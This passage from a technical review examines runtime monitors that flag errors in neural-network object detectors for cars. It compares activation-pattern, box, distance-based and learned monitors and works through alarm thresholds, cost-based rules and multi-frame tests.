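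A new image of a familiar kind will often differ from every stored pattern in a neuron or two. The monitor therefore tolerates a small Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If the store contains 001, a tolerance of 1 also admits 101, 011 and 000. Cheng and colleagues tested several tolerances on a classifier of handwritten digits, which was wrong on 1.19% of images, and on a classifier of traffic signs, which was wrong on 3.27%. The share of digit errors caught follows from their other figures:

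| Tolerance | Digits: images with an alarm | Digits: alarms that were errors | Digits: errors caught | Signs: images with an alarm | Signs: alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | – | – | – | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the monitor misses more errors. For digits, increasing the tolerance from 0 to 2 tripled the share of alarms that were correct and cut the detection rate from 69% to 16%.

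The figure of 54.54% for traffic signs comes from a monitor that handled only the stop sign and read only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. All eight percentages for signs fit counts out of 240 images, so the last row probably represents 11 alarms, of which 6 were errors. With a tolerance of 0, the same monitor had found 8 errors, so with a tolerance of 3 it caught at most three quarters of them.

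Cheng and colleagues emphasise that an alarm is always genuine, in the sense that no correctly classified training image produced a similar pattern. They expect this certainty to help with safety certification. However, it applies only to the training set, and the model had answered correctly in 5 of the 11 cases that raised an alarm in the sign test.

The method also scales badly. It stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of 0/1 strings, which in practice can handle about 200 neurons. For larger layers, engineers have to select the neurons that most affect the chosen class. An on/off pattern also doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. The activations (3, 1) and (9, 7) both become the pattern 11, so the monitor can't distinguish them.

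### Interval boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead store a range for each neuron and class, from the smallest to the largest activation over the correctly classified training images. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron falls outside its range for the predicted class. With two neurons the ranges form a rectangle, and with more they form a higher-dimensional box. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 2,000 stored numbers per class and at most 2,000 comparisons per image.

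Suppose four correct "pedestrian" outputs in training came with the activations (1, 1), (2, 2), (7, 6) and (8, 7). The box runs from 1 to 8 for the first neuron and from 1 to 7 for the second. New activations of (9, 7) raise an alarm, but (6, 4) and (1, 7) do not, even though no training image produced activations near (1, 7). The box therefore never raises an alarm for activations recorded in training, but it can miss new ones.

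Grouping the training points before drawing the boxes reduces the empty space inside them. Here the points form two clusters. In one, both neurons have values between 1 and 2. In the other, the first neuron is between 7 and 8 and the second is between 6 and 7. With a box around each cluster, both (6, 4) and (1, 7) raise an alarm. But if engineers make the clusters too small, each box covers little more than a single training image, and almost every new image raises an alarm.

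*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds boxes for the network's mistakes. Suppose the network also wrongly reported a pedestrian for two training images with activations of (3, 3) and (4, 4). The monitor accepts an output if its activations lie only in a box of correct outputs, rejects it if they lie outside all such boxes, and returns "uncertain" if they lie in a box of each kind. The single large box around the correct outputs contains both mistakes, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for any similar image. The two smaller boxes contain neither mistake. Frequent "uncertain" results during development therefore suggest that the boxes are too coarse, or that correct and wrong outputs have similar activations in that layer, in which case engineers should try another layer.

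The tests in both papers mainly measured whether the monitor could recognise images of unknown classes. When Wu and colleagues mixed pictures of clothing with handwritten digits, their monitor seldom flagged a digit but accepted many of the clothing pictures until they made the clusters smaller. These tests provide little evidence of whether a monitor would notice when the detector misses an object of a known class, such as a pedestrian.

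Boxes also tend to raise more false alarms in wide layers. If a new image resembles the training images, the chance that a given neuron sets a new minimum or maximum is 2/(n + 1) for n training images. With 10,000 training images that chance is 0.02%, but with 1,000 independent neurons, at least one would leave its range in about 18% of ordinary images. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the figure. Engineers can also lower it by widening every range slightly, but the monitor then accepts more unusual activations.

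### Distances from familiar activations

A distance says how unusual the activations are, where a box only says whether they are inside or outside. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the most common one for neural networks, the Mahalanobis distance. Let φ(x) be the list of activations for image x. Engineers compute the mean μ_c for each class c over its N_c training images, and one covariance matrix S over all N training images:

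μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ(x_i), summed over the images of class c

S = (1/N) Σ (φ(x_i) − μ_c)(φ(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all images, each with the mean of its own class

The matrix S describes how much each activation varies around its class mean and how pairs of activations vary together. The monitor's score for a new image is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

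The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images hardly vary. Suppose a class has a mean of (5, 5), a variance of 4 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second, and no correlation between the two. The points (8, 5) and (5, 8) are both three units from the mean, but the first scores 9/4 = 2.25 and the second 9/0.25 = 36. This weighting lets the monitor detect changes in directions that the classifier hardly uses, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal.

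The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for every class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that some networks violate this assumption badly. It compares two accurate image classifiers, with each monitor's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The monitor wrongly accepted 31.3% of unfamiliar images with the first classifier and 58.2% with the second. In the second network, the overall size of the activations varied much more than the formula allows, and images with small activations looked familiar regardless of their content. Even a completely black image can pass, because it barely activates the network. A monitor in a car could therefore accept images from a camera that is covered or facing a very dark road.

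Müller and Hein correct this by dividing each activation vector by its length before computing anything else, which keeps only its direction. The change consistently improved detection of unfamiliar images across 44 networks and requires no retraining.

Nearest-neighbour monitors make no assumption about the shape of the data. They store the activations of the training images and measure how far the current ones are from the closest. With z for the current activations scaled to length 1 and z_(k) for the k-th closest stored set, the score is

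s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A larger k makes the score less dependent on one odd training image. Yatbaz and colleagues used a variant, the mean squared distance to the 50 nearest frames in which their lidar detector had missed no objects. Its AUROC for finding frames with a missed object was 0.617. The store would hold 19,467 frames of 3,200 numbers each, about 250 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A plain search compares the current frame with all of them.

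Both kinds of distance become less reliable when a layer has many neurons. *CORE* (2026) describes how the covariance estimate breaks down in high dimensions. For instance, S has no inverse when there are fewer training images than neurons. Nearest-neighbour search is affected by "hubs", a few stored points that are close to a disproportionate number of others, which can make an unfamiliar image appear to have a near neighbour.

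The more basic problem for an error monitor is that unusual activations and wrong outputs don't always occur together. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this on familiar images with a classifier that was wrong 7% of the time. The largest softmax probability ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance to the mean activations of the predicted class. Adding entropy and this distance to the softmax probability lowered its AUROC to 0.881. The study used one small dataset and one training run, and its distance ignored correlations between activations, so a Mahalanobis distance might do better. But in Shin and Kim's comparison on shifted images, no score based only on internal features beat the softmax score on their vision transformer either.

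*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) identifies two reasons for such failures. The activations of familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap, as in one case where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Or irrelevant activations may obscure the useful ones. When the study used the unfamiliar images to select the most informative directions, the same distance worked better than two more elaborate scores. A monitor in operation has no images already identified as unfamiliar, but during development engineers have labelled errors and can use them to find out which activations matter.

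### Quantile markers for hardware and input faults

Some faults change the activations so much that a few coarse measurements are enough to detect them. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) studies flipped bits in memory and images degraded by noise, blur or low contrast. A flipped bit can make a number enormous. For example, 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number becomes about 1.7 × 10^38 if the highest bit of its exponent flips. Image noise instead shifts many activations slightly.

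One monitor uses feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter in a layer produces. It adds up the activations in each map, sorts the sums within a layer, and takes 11 quantiles: the minimum, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on of the sums lie, and the maximum. A memory fault mainly shifts the maximum, while a corrupted image shifts several of the lower and middle quantiles. The monitor compares each quantile with its range over fault-free images and passes the results to a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that an engineer can read and check.

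The full version reads 825 quantiles from 75 layers of a YOLO detector. Geissler and colleagues removed the less useful ones and found that two or three quantiles from two or three layers were enough for every object detector they tried. The reduced monitors detected 96 to 99% of the harmful faults, and 92 to 97% of their alarms were correct. These monitors added 0.3 to 1.6% to the detectors' running time.

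These results are far better than those of any other monitor in this section, but the task is much easier. Geissler and colleagues injected the faults themselves and counted a fault as harmful if it caused misses or false detections that the detector did not make without it. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the grey coat on a clean image with working hardware, there is no shift for the monitor to detect. About two thirds of the data contained faults, whereas nearly every frame on the road is free of them, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false. A quantile monitor is best used as a lightweight check for a failing camera or processor, alongside a monitor for ordinary errors.

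### Monitors trained on the detector's own errors

A learned monitor uses labelled errors to find out which activations matter. Engineers save the activations for each frame that they have labelled as right or wrong, and train a second, much smaller model to predict the label. In its simplest form this model computes a weighted sum of the activations z and turns it into a probability:

p(error) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

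Training sets the weights w and the constant b. With a distance, any departure from the familiar counts as suspicious. The weighted sum can instead give no weight to a harmless change and a large weight to a subtle one that accompanies misses. But training the monitor requires hundreds or thousands of examples of the detector failing.

Yatbaz and colleagues built such a monitor, TRIM, for CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in lidar data. Saving every activation would take too many resources, so TRIM reduces each feature map to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. With 640 feature maps from three places in the network, this gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A small network takes the numbers for the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, as input and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current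 frame.

They trained it on 22,507 frames from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes, and tested it on 6,019 frames from other scenes. Of these test frames, 918 contained a miss. The best version read two of the three places in the network. Its AUROC was 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with four. At a detection rate of 95%, the extra frames lowered the false-alarm rate from 81.8% to 75.9%. The gain was larger than the variation between training runs, but it was measured on only one set of 150 test scenes and might not hold on another.

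The false-alarm rates for the best version make clear how far it is from practical use. The last column follows from the numbers of right and wrong frames in the test:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

A random alarm would be right 15% of the time. At the 95% setting, the car would receive an alarm in about four frames out of five, so the alarms would provide almost no information. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism by itself. TRIM does run quickly. The small network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the five statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card.

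Keser and Knoll did the same for camera images with LFA, short for Layer Feature Attention. It takes the average of every feature map at four depths of the detector's main network and learns how much weight to give each depth. They tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on the larger and more varied BDD100K. They compared it with a monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores and one trained on the last of the four layers. These are the AUROCs for finding frames with a missed object:

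| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer only | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA performed best each time, but its lead over the confidence scores shrank from 0.06 and 0.11 on KITTI to 0.01 and 0.02 on BDD100K. On the more varied data, then, a monitor that used four layers of activations was very little better than one that used only the model's output. Using only the last layer was slightly worse than using the confidence scores.

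A higher AUROC also did not guarantee fewer missed errors at the threshold used. With DETR on KITTI, LFA had the higher AUROC but missed 21% of the error frames, while the last-layer monitor missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to a shortage of error frames, but their figures suggest that more than half of the test frames contained an error. The last-layer monitor's F1 score of 0.95 implies that about 96% of its alarms were right, which is possible with an AUROC of 0.89 only if error frames were in the majority. When errors are that common, a monitor that raises an alarm on nearly every frame gets a good F1 score.

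### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

A monitor that reads only the detector's activations depends on what the detector has learned to represent. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add a second source. Their monitor, KGFP, runs each image through the detector, a version of YOLO, and through DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. It converts the detector's activations into a list of 64 numbers and DINO's description of the image into another 64. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists e₁ and e₂:

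s(x) = (e₁ · e₂)/(‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Each training image is labeled safe if the detector found every person in it and unsafe if it missed anyone. Training adjusts the conversion so that the two lists point in nearly the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost at right angles, so an input that neither model can handle should produce an alarm by default.

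Zimmermann and colleagues used the monitor as a gate that rejects suspicious images, with a threshold at which it wrongly rejects 5% of safe images. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people without the gate and 84.5% in the images that the gate accepted. With gates based on nearest neighbours and two other measures of unfamiliarity, the detector found only about 65%.

The rate rises to 84.5% because the gate rejects images in which the detector missed many people, not because the detector finds more of them. Suppose the photographs show 1,000 people, of whom the detector finds 643. If the gate rejects images showing 400 people, including 136 whom the detector found, the accepted images show 600 people, of whom the detector found 507, or 84.5%. A gate that rejected images showing 900 people and kept images showing 100, of whom the detector found 84 or 85, would score about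 the same, but a car using it would spend nearly all its time in its fallback response.

Recall on accepted images therefore means little without the share rejected. The published figures set a lower limit on the share of people in rejected images. Even if everyone the detector found was in an accepted image, the accepted images could contain at most 643/0.845 = 761 of the 1,000 people. So the rejected images must have contained at least 24% of the people, although the gate rejected only about 5% of the safe images. Another measure, such as a second sensor or a lower speed, has to protect everyone in the rejected images.

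The result was much weaker on six kinds of shifted image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. With the threshold unchanged, KGFP's recall on accepted images averaged 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for nearest neighbours and 29.1% with no gate. Nearest neighbours did better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on both ordinary and novel images, which its own results contradict. In bad weather, the shift most relevant to a car, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

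Part of the problem may be the fixed threshold, which was chosen on ordinary photographs and let through too many unsafe images among the shifted ones. KGFP's score still ranked the shifted images fairly well. Its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images fell from 0.929 on ordinary photographs to 0.803 on shifted ones, which is still well above the 0.689 of nearest neighbours.

KGFP also had an advantage in the comparison on ordinary photographs, because it learned from labelled failures while the nearest-neighbour gate saw only safe images. A plain network trained on the same labels reached 69.1% with DINO's description alone and 83.7% with both models' features. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining labels with detector activations, and the angle between the two lists adds less than a percentage point. The second vision model also has to process every image,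 which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge is a significant drawback for a system that must react in real time.

### Which layers to read and what access that takes

Early monitors read layers close to the output, which were assumed to contain the most meaningful features. Later results do not support a general rule for choosing layers. In TRIM, a middle layer alone had an AUROC of 0.694, while the layer closest to the output of the three tested had only 0.637, and adding it to the other two lowered their result from 0.704 to 0.692. LFA gave most weight to the second of its four layers on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, and almost none to the first. Geissler and colleagues usually needed one layer in the first half and another near the end, the latter to catch memory faults wherever they occur. Wu and colleagues found the output layer best for handwritten digits and the fourth from last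 best for clothing, and concluded that no law yet predicts the best choice. Engineers therefore have to try several layers on labelled errors from their own detector.

How the monitor summarises a layer may matter as much as which layer it reads. A distant pedestrian might occupy 6 cells of an 80 by 80 feature map. If the pedestrian raises the activation in those cells by 1, the map's average rises by less than 0.001. The 95th percentile hardly changes, because 6 cells are only 0.1% of the map. The maximum changes only if the pedestrian causes the strongest response anywhere in the frame, which is unlikely for somebody the detector misses. Summaries of whole maps therefore mostly describe the scene. To preserve the signal from one person, a monitor would have to read the activations at each location and use labels that also refer to locations.

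All these methods require engineers to read the detector's hidden layers while it runs. None of them changes the detector's weights, so a supplier could provide the activations of a few chosen layers without letting anyone modify the model. But the supplier has to agree to this in advance, because software that speeds up a network for a car's processor often merges layers, and the intermediate values may no longer exist in memory. The methods based on patterns, boxes and distances also need the training images, or similar ones, to build the store. A learned monitor doesn't need those, but it does need labelled images from outside the detector's training set.

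### Errors or merely difficult scenes

TRIM, LFA and KGFP all label whole frames, and crowded frames are more likely to count as errors. A monitor can therefore achieve a respectable AUROC by estimating how many objects are present. The lidar study gives a hint of how much this matters, because low confidence was worse than chance at finding its error frames, with an AUROC of 0.436. Raising the alarm at high confidence instead would reach 0.564 merely by favouring crowded frames. Part of TRIM's 0.704 may also come from favouring crowded frames, and Yatbaz and colleagues did not compare TRIM with a simple count of objects.

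There is some evidence that activations contain more information than the number of objects in view. A detector's confidence scores already give a fair idea of that number, and LFA clearly outperformed a monitor trained on those scores on KITTI, though only barely on BDD100K.

An engineer can test for the effect of crowding by training a monitor on only the number and size of the reported boxes, then measuring how much adding the activations improves it. Another test is to compute the AUROC separately for frames with the same number of real objects. If it drops to 0.5 within each group, the monitor has only learned to recognise busy streets. A car could still use such a signal to slow down where misses are likely, but in a city centre the alarm would sound almost constantly, and it would not help the car decide whether to brake for a pedestrian beside a particular van.

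## Fitting the monitor and setting its alarm rule

Every monitor must turn its signals into a decision about whether to raise an alarm. To get that decision right, engineers need examples of the detector's errors and a rule for how suspicious frames must look, and for how long, before the car reacts.

### Finding enough errors to learn from

The detector's own training images contain too few of its errors to learn from. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one image classifier, which sorted pictures into 65 classes, was right on 98% of its training images but on only 39% of held-out images of the same kind. A monitor fitted to the training images would have learned from a 2% error rate and then been used where the error rate was 61%. The gap is often smaller. On wildlife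 photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to around 90%, which still means about twice as many errors.

Held-out images avoid this problem, but a good detector makes few errors on them. At an error rate of 2%, it gets 200 of 10,000 held-out frames wrong. If these errors come in runs of 20 frames, or two seconds, there are only ten incidents. A monitor that takes thousands of activations as input can memorise ten incidents without learning anything that helps it detect new ones. Rahman and colleagues describe monitors that learn from a model's past successes and failures, but a new detector has no such history. Engineers can record more driving, which is slow, or deliberately cause the detector to fail.

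### Degrading images on purpose

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out a method for this and tried it on a classifier that reads speed-limit signs. It has seven steps:

1. Identify what could harm the model's performance in operation, and choose image transformations that imitate it.
2. Apply every combination of these transformations, at several strengths, to a set of clean images.
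3. Run the model on each degraded set and record its accuracy.
4. Label each set with a safety level that depends on that accuracy.
5. Split the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train a second network to predict the safety level from the image alone.
7. Test this network, which is the monitor.

For the signs, they chose haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a haze colour C at a strength ε between 0 and 1:

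x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. After looking at their first images, Vardal and colleagues lowered the maximum strength to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to keep the images realistic. They combined five strengths of haze with five of blur and applied all 25 combinations to 4,110 clean images, which produced 102,750 images.

The classifier was right on 98% of the clean images. Vardal and colleagues assumed that a car could drive normally while accuracy was above 70%, should limit its speed when accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and should stop or hand over control below 40%. Of the 25 sets, 15 fell into the top band, 7 into the middle and 3 into the bottom. The monitor assigned 92% of images to the right band, whereas always answering "normal" would have been right for 60%.

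Each label applies to a whole set of images. If the classifier reads 71% of the signs in a set correctly, all the images in that set count as normal, including the 29% that it misreads. The monitor therefore learns to recognise image quality that makes the classifier likely to fail, but it cannot learn to detect an error on a clear image. To build an error monitor, engineers could keep the first three steps and then label each image by whether the classifier read it correctly.

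The 92% figure may also be optimistic. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them, so copies of the same sign with different amounts of haze probably ended up in both the training and test data. The test used only haze strengths that were used in training. They present the work as a first demonstration and plan to test it on more realistic examples.

### What simulated bad weather leaves out

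The haze formula adds the same amount of haze to every pixel, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If fog lets through half the light from a pedestrian 40 m away, it lets through 84% at 10 m and only 25% at 80 m. A monitor trained on uniform haze may therefore learn to detect greying across the whole image and miss fog that mainly hides the far end of the street.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They ran the models on artificially degraded images and on photographs of real bad weather, then measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed. Averaged over all the artificial degradations, the correlation was 0.76. For snow it was 0.87, but for fog only 0.35. Changing the brightness was a poor substitute for real night,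 with a correlation of 0.27. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial degradation is a reliable stand-in for real degradation on average. A correlation of 0.87 means that models that perform well in artificial snow also tend to perform well in real snow, which may be enough for choosing between models. A monitor needs a closer match, because the correlation doesn't show whether a given model misses the same pedestrians in both kinds of snow, or whether its activations look similar when it does.

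*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, includes a useful check on the strength of its artificial rain and snow. Both must be between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on selected measures of appearance. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that models respond to artificial weather as they do to real weather.

Adding haze to images does not reproduce the errors a detector makes in clear conditions, such as missing an adult in a grey coat beside a van at noon. Engineers can create more cases of that kind by pasting people partly behind vehicles, but only if they think of the case first. Degraded images are therefore best used to add errors in known bad conditions, alongside held-out images that contain the detector's ordinary mistakes.

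### A yes/no alarm or a predicted size of error

With labelled examples, engineers can train a monitor to classify an output as right or wrong, or to estimate how wrong it is. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue for estimating the size of the error in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*. They examined several popular detectors of distribution shift and found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift did not necessarily suit another. But the detectors' scores often had a fairly strong relationship with the model's loss, a number that increases as an output gets further from the ground truth.

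They therefore fitted a simple statistical model to predict the loss from such scores, training it on artificially altered images and testing it on naturally occurring shifts. For a network that outlines polyps in bowel images, the predicted loss was off by 5% on average. This is equivalent to an average error of 0.03 in the estimated overlap ratio between the network's outline and the true one.

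Predicting the size of an error allows a graded response. The car could slow down for a moderate predicted error and brake for a large one, and engineers could move either threshold without refitting the monitor. They would still need the thresholds, because the car must at some point either brake or not.

A low average error can also hide serious failures. If the estimate were exact for 97 images out of 100 and off by 1.0 for the other three, the average error would be only 0.03. The loss for a street scene adds up contributions from many objects, so slightly misplaced boxes around ten parked cars could outweigh one missed pedestrian. For a car, it would be better to predict a quantity tied to the hazard, such as the number of missed road users in the corridor ahead.

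### Alarms per hour

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs. At 10 frames per second, with 2% of frames wrong, an hour of driving contains 720 wrong frames and 35,280 correct ones. The table shows what three thresholds might do, with illustrative rates:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed errors | Alarms that are right |
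|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 360 | 353 | 360 | 51% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 576 | 1,764 | 144 | 25% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 684 | 7,056 | 36 | 9% |

In the middle row, the monitor raises an alarm every 1.5 seconds on average, and three out of four alarms are false, even though the two rates look respectable. Most alarms are false because correct frames are 49 times as common as wrong ones, while a wrong frame is only 16 times as likely as a correct one to raise an alarm.

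The share of alarms that are correct therefore depends on the conditions as much as on the monitor. If the model is wrong on 1% of frames by day and 11% at night, 14% of alarms at the middle threshold are correct by day and 66% at night, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

*Removable Defects* (2026) gives the standard answer, a rule that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. It weighs the two costs in the same way as Taylor and colleagues did to decide which boxes to keep. With p for the probability that the current output is wrong, M for the cost of a missed error and F for the cost of a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when

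p > F/(F + M)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever p, the estimated probability of an error, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Most of the alarms just above that threshold will be false, but raising them still does less expected harm than not raising them.

Engineers can also use measured rates to choose a threshold, given how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the table, lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 216 more errors but adds 1,411 false alarms, or 6.5 per extra error caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 108 errors and adds 49 false alarms for each. Of the three, the high threshold is best if a miss is less than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the low one if it is more than 49 times as bad, and the middle one in between.

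A false alarm on an empty street at 30 km/h causes a small jolt, but on a motorway it may cause a rear-end collision. *Removable Defects* calls the alarm threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system should be able to adjust it when the stakes change.

For polyp detection, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used illustrative dollar costs, partly based on US medical figures. A correct result without an alarm costs $635 per patient, and an undetected failure costs $6,735. If the monitor calls in a clinician, the cost is $1,905 when the model was wrong and $1,955 when it was right. A false alarm thus adds $1,320 to the cost of a correct result, and a missed error costs $4,830 more than a caught one. By Chow's rule, the monitor should call the clinician when the model is more than 21% likely to be wrong.

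This calculation needs accurate probabilities, but a learned monitor's outputs are often too high. Engineers commonly train it on data with a much higher share of errors than occurs on the road, because otherwise it would have too few errors to learn from. If the perception model is wrong on half the training frames but only 2% of frames in operation, the monitor's odds of an error are 49 times too high. An output of 0.5 then means a probability of 2%, and an output of 0.9 means about 16%. Engineers must correct for this difference before using the outputs in the calculation.

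Chow's rule also assumes that an alarm on a real error prevents the harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, dropped that assumption when they studied monitors for simulated robot arms. They calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on the alarms is still better than ignoring them. In a simplified form, with a share p of outputs wrong and a detection rate d, it is

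f* = (p/(1 − p)) × d × (saving per caught error)/(cost per false alarm)

With 2% of frames wrong and a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% breaks even if the benefit of catching an error is about three times the loss from a false alarm. A late alarm brings less benefit. One of the robot monitors recognised 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. In that test, an alarm stopped the robot and made it start again, so a late alarm saved little time. The break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%, while the monitor's rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a rate of only 2.0 to 3.3%.

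Those limits are so strict because a failed attempt only wasted a little time in a simulator. Missing a pedestrian is far worse, so a car can tolerate more false alarms. Two other findings are more relevant to cars. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set every threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new data the rate was 7.25% for the monitor above and averaged 26.5% for one that read the robot model's internal state. In the running example, 26.5% would mean about 9,300 false alarms an hour. They also found that responding to the same alarms more mildly, with a short recovery movement instead of a restart, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. A car's designer can similarly set a low threshold for easing off the accelerator and a high one for emergency braking.

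### Requiring several suspicious frames

In the running example, no threshold on single frames gives both few misses and few false alarms. But an error on a single frame rarely matters for a car, so Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor for continuous data could wait for several high-risk inputs before warning.

For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when three of the last five frames are suspicious. With the middle threshold, a wrong frame is suspicious with a probability of 0.8 and a correct one with a probability of 0.05. If frames were independent and the error lasted for all five, the probability of at least three suspicious frames would be

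10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

For five correct frames, the same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, so both rates improve. If the window moves forward one frame at a time, about 40 windows an hour would raise a false alarm, compared with 1,764 single frames. Some of those 40 windows would belong to the same alarm because neighbouring windows overlap.

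The rule delays the alarm by 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels up to 7 m. This uses up part of the 1.7 seconds available to respond to a pedestrian 40 m away. The rule will also usually not trigger an alarm for an error that lasts only two frames, which is acceptable if the tracker bridges gaps that short.

But neighbouring frames are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. An odd shadow that makes one correct frame look suspicious will usually do the same to the next ones. Suppose half the false alarms come from scenes like this, in which every frame of the window is suspicious, and the other half are independent. The false-alarm rate per window is then 2.5%, about 20 times the calculated 0.12%. If all false alarms came from such scenes, the rate would be 5%, and waiting would gain nothing.

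Dependence between frames also lowers the detection rate. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of error frames overall, but 10% of errors never look suspicious because the internal state shows no trace of the missed person. The monitor must then flag 89% of the frames in the remaining errors, and the three-of-five rule detects 89% of all errors, rather than the 94.2% it would detect if frames were independent. Dependence may also explain why Yatbaz and colleagues gained so little when their lidar monitor used four frames instead of one.

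Engineers should therefore measure the rule's rates on recorded sequences rather than calculate them from single-frame rates. Using only every third frame makes the frames less alike, but five such frames span more than a second.

### Adding up the evidence

The three-of-five rule treats a frame just over the threshold like one far above it. A cumulative-sum test uses the size of each score. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each frame's score s:

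new S = max(0, old S + s − k)

The alarm sounds when the total S exceeds a limit h. Engineers set k between the typical scores of correct and wrong frames, so S stays near zero in normal driving and grows during an error. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the alarm sounds.

With k = 0.45 and h = 0.6, scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 bring the total to 0.25, 0.40 and 0.75, which raises an alarm at the third frame. Two scores of 0.95 bring the total to 1.0 and raise the alarm at the second frame. A steady score of 0.55 adds 0.1 per frame and raises the alarm at the seventh frame. A three-of-five rule with a threshold of 0.6 would never raise an alarm for that steady score.

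The cumulative sum has the same weakness of treating similar frames as new evidence. If an odd shadow stays in view, the test counts it ten times a second.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) uses a related test. A martingale is a quantity that, like a gambler's money in a fair game, keeps the same expected value as long as nothing changes. If it starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 100 without a change is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The paper ran two martingales together on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, to detect a change and to tell a degraded sensor from a new environment. They identified every change correctly, sooner than an earlier method, and raised no false alerts. In the same simulator, the method in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) raised an alert before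 a vision-based controller failed, and raised none when conditions stayed the same.

These results concern lasting changes, such as nightfall or a camera knocked out of position, where a monitor can collect evidence over many frames. There is no time for that when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A car could use a short window to catch missed objects and a slower sequential test to detect changes in conditions.

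### Combining several signals

A monitor can raise an alarm when any of its signals is suspicious or only when all of them are. *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robots, raises an alarm when either of its two signals is suspicious. One signal detects failures and the other predicts them. Each has its own thresholds, which vary during the task and come from held-out successful runs.

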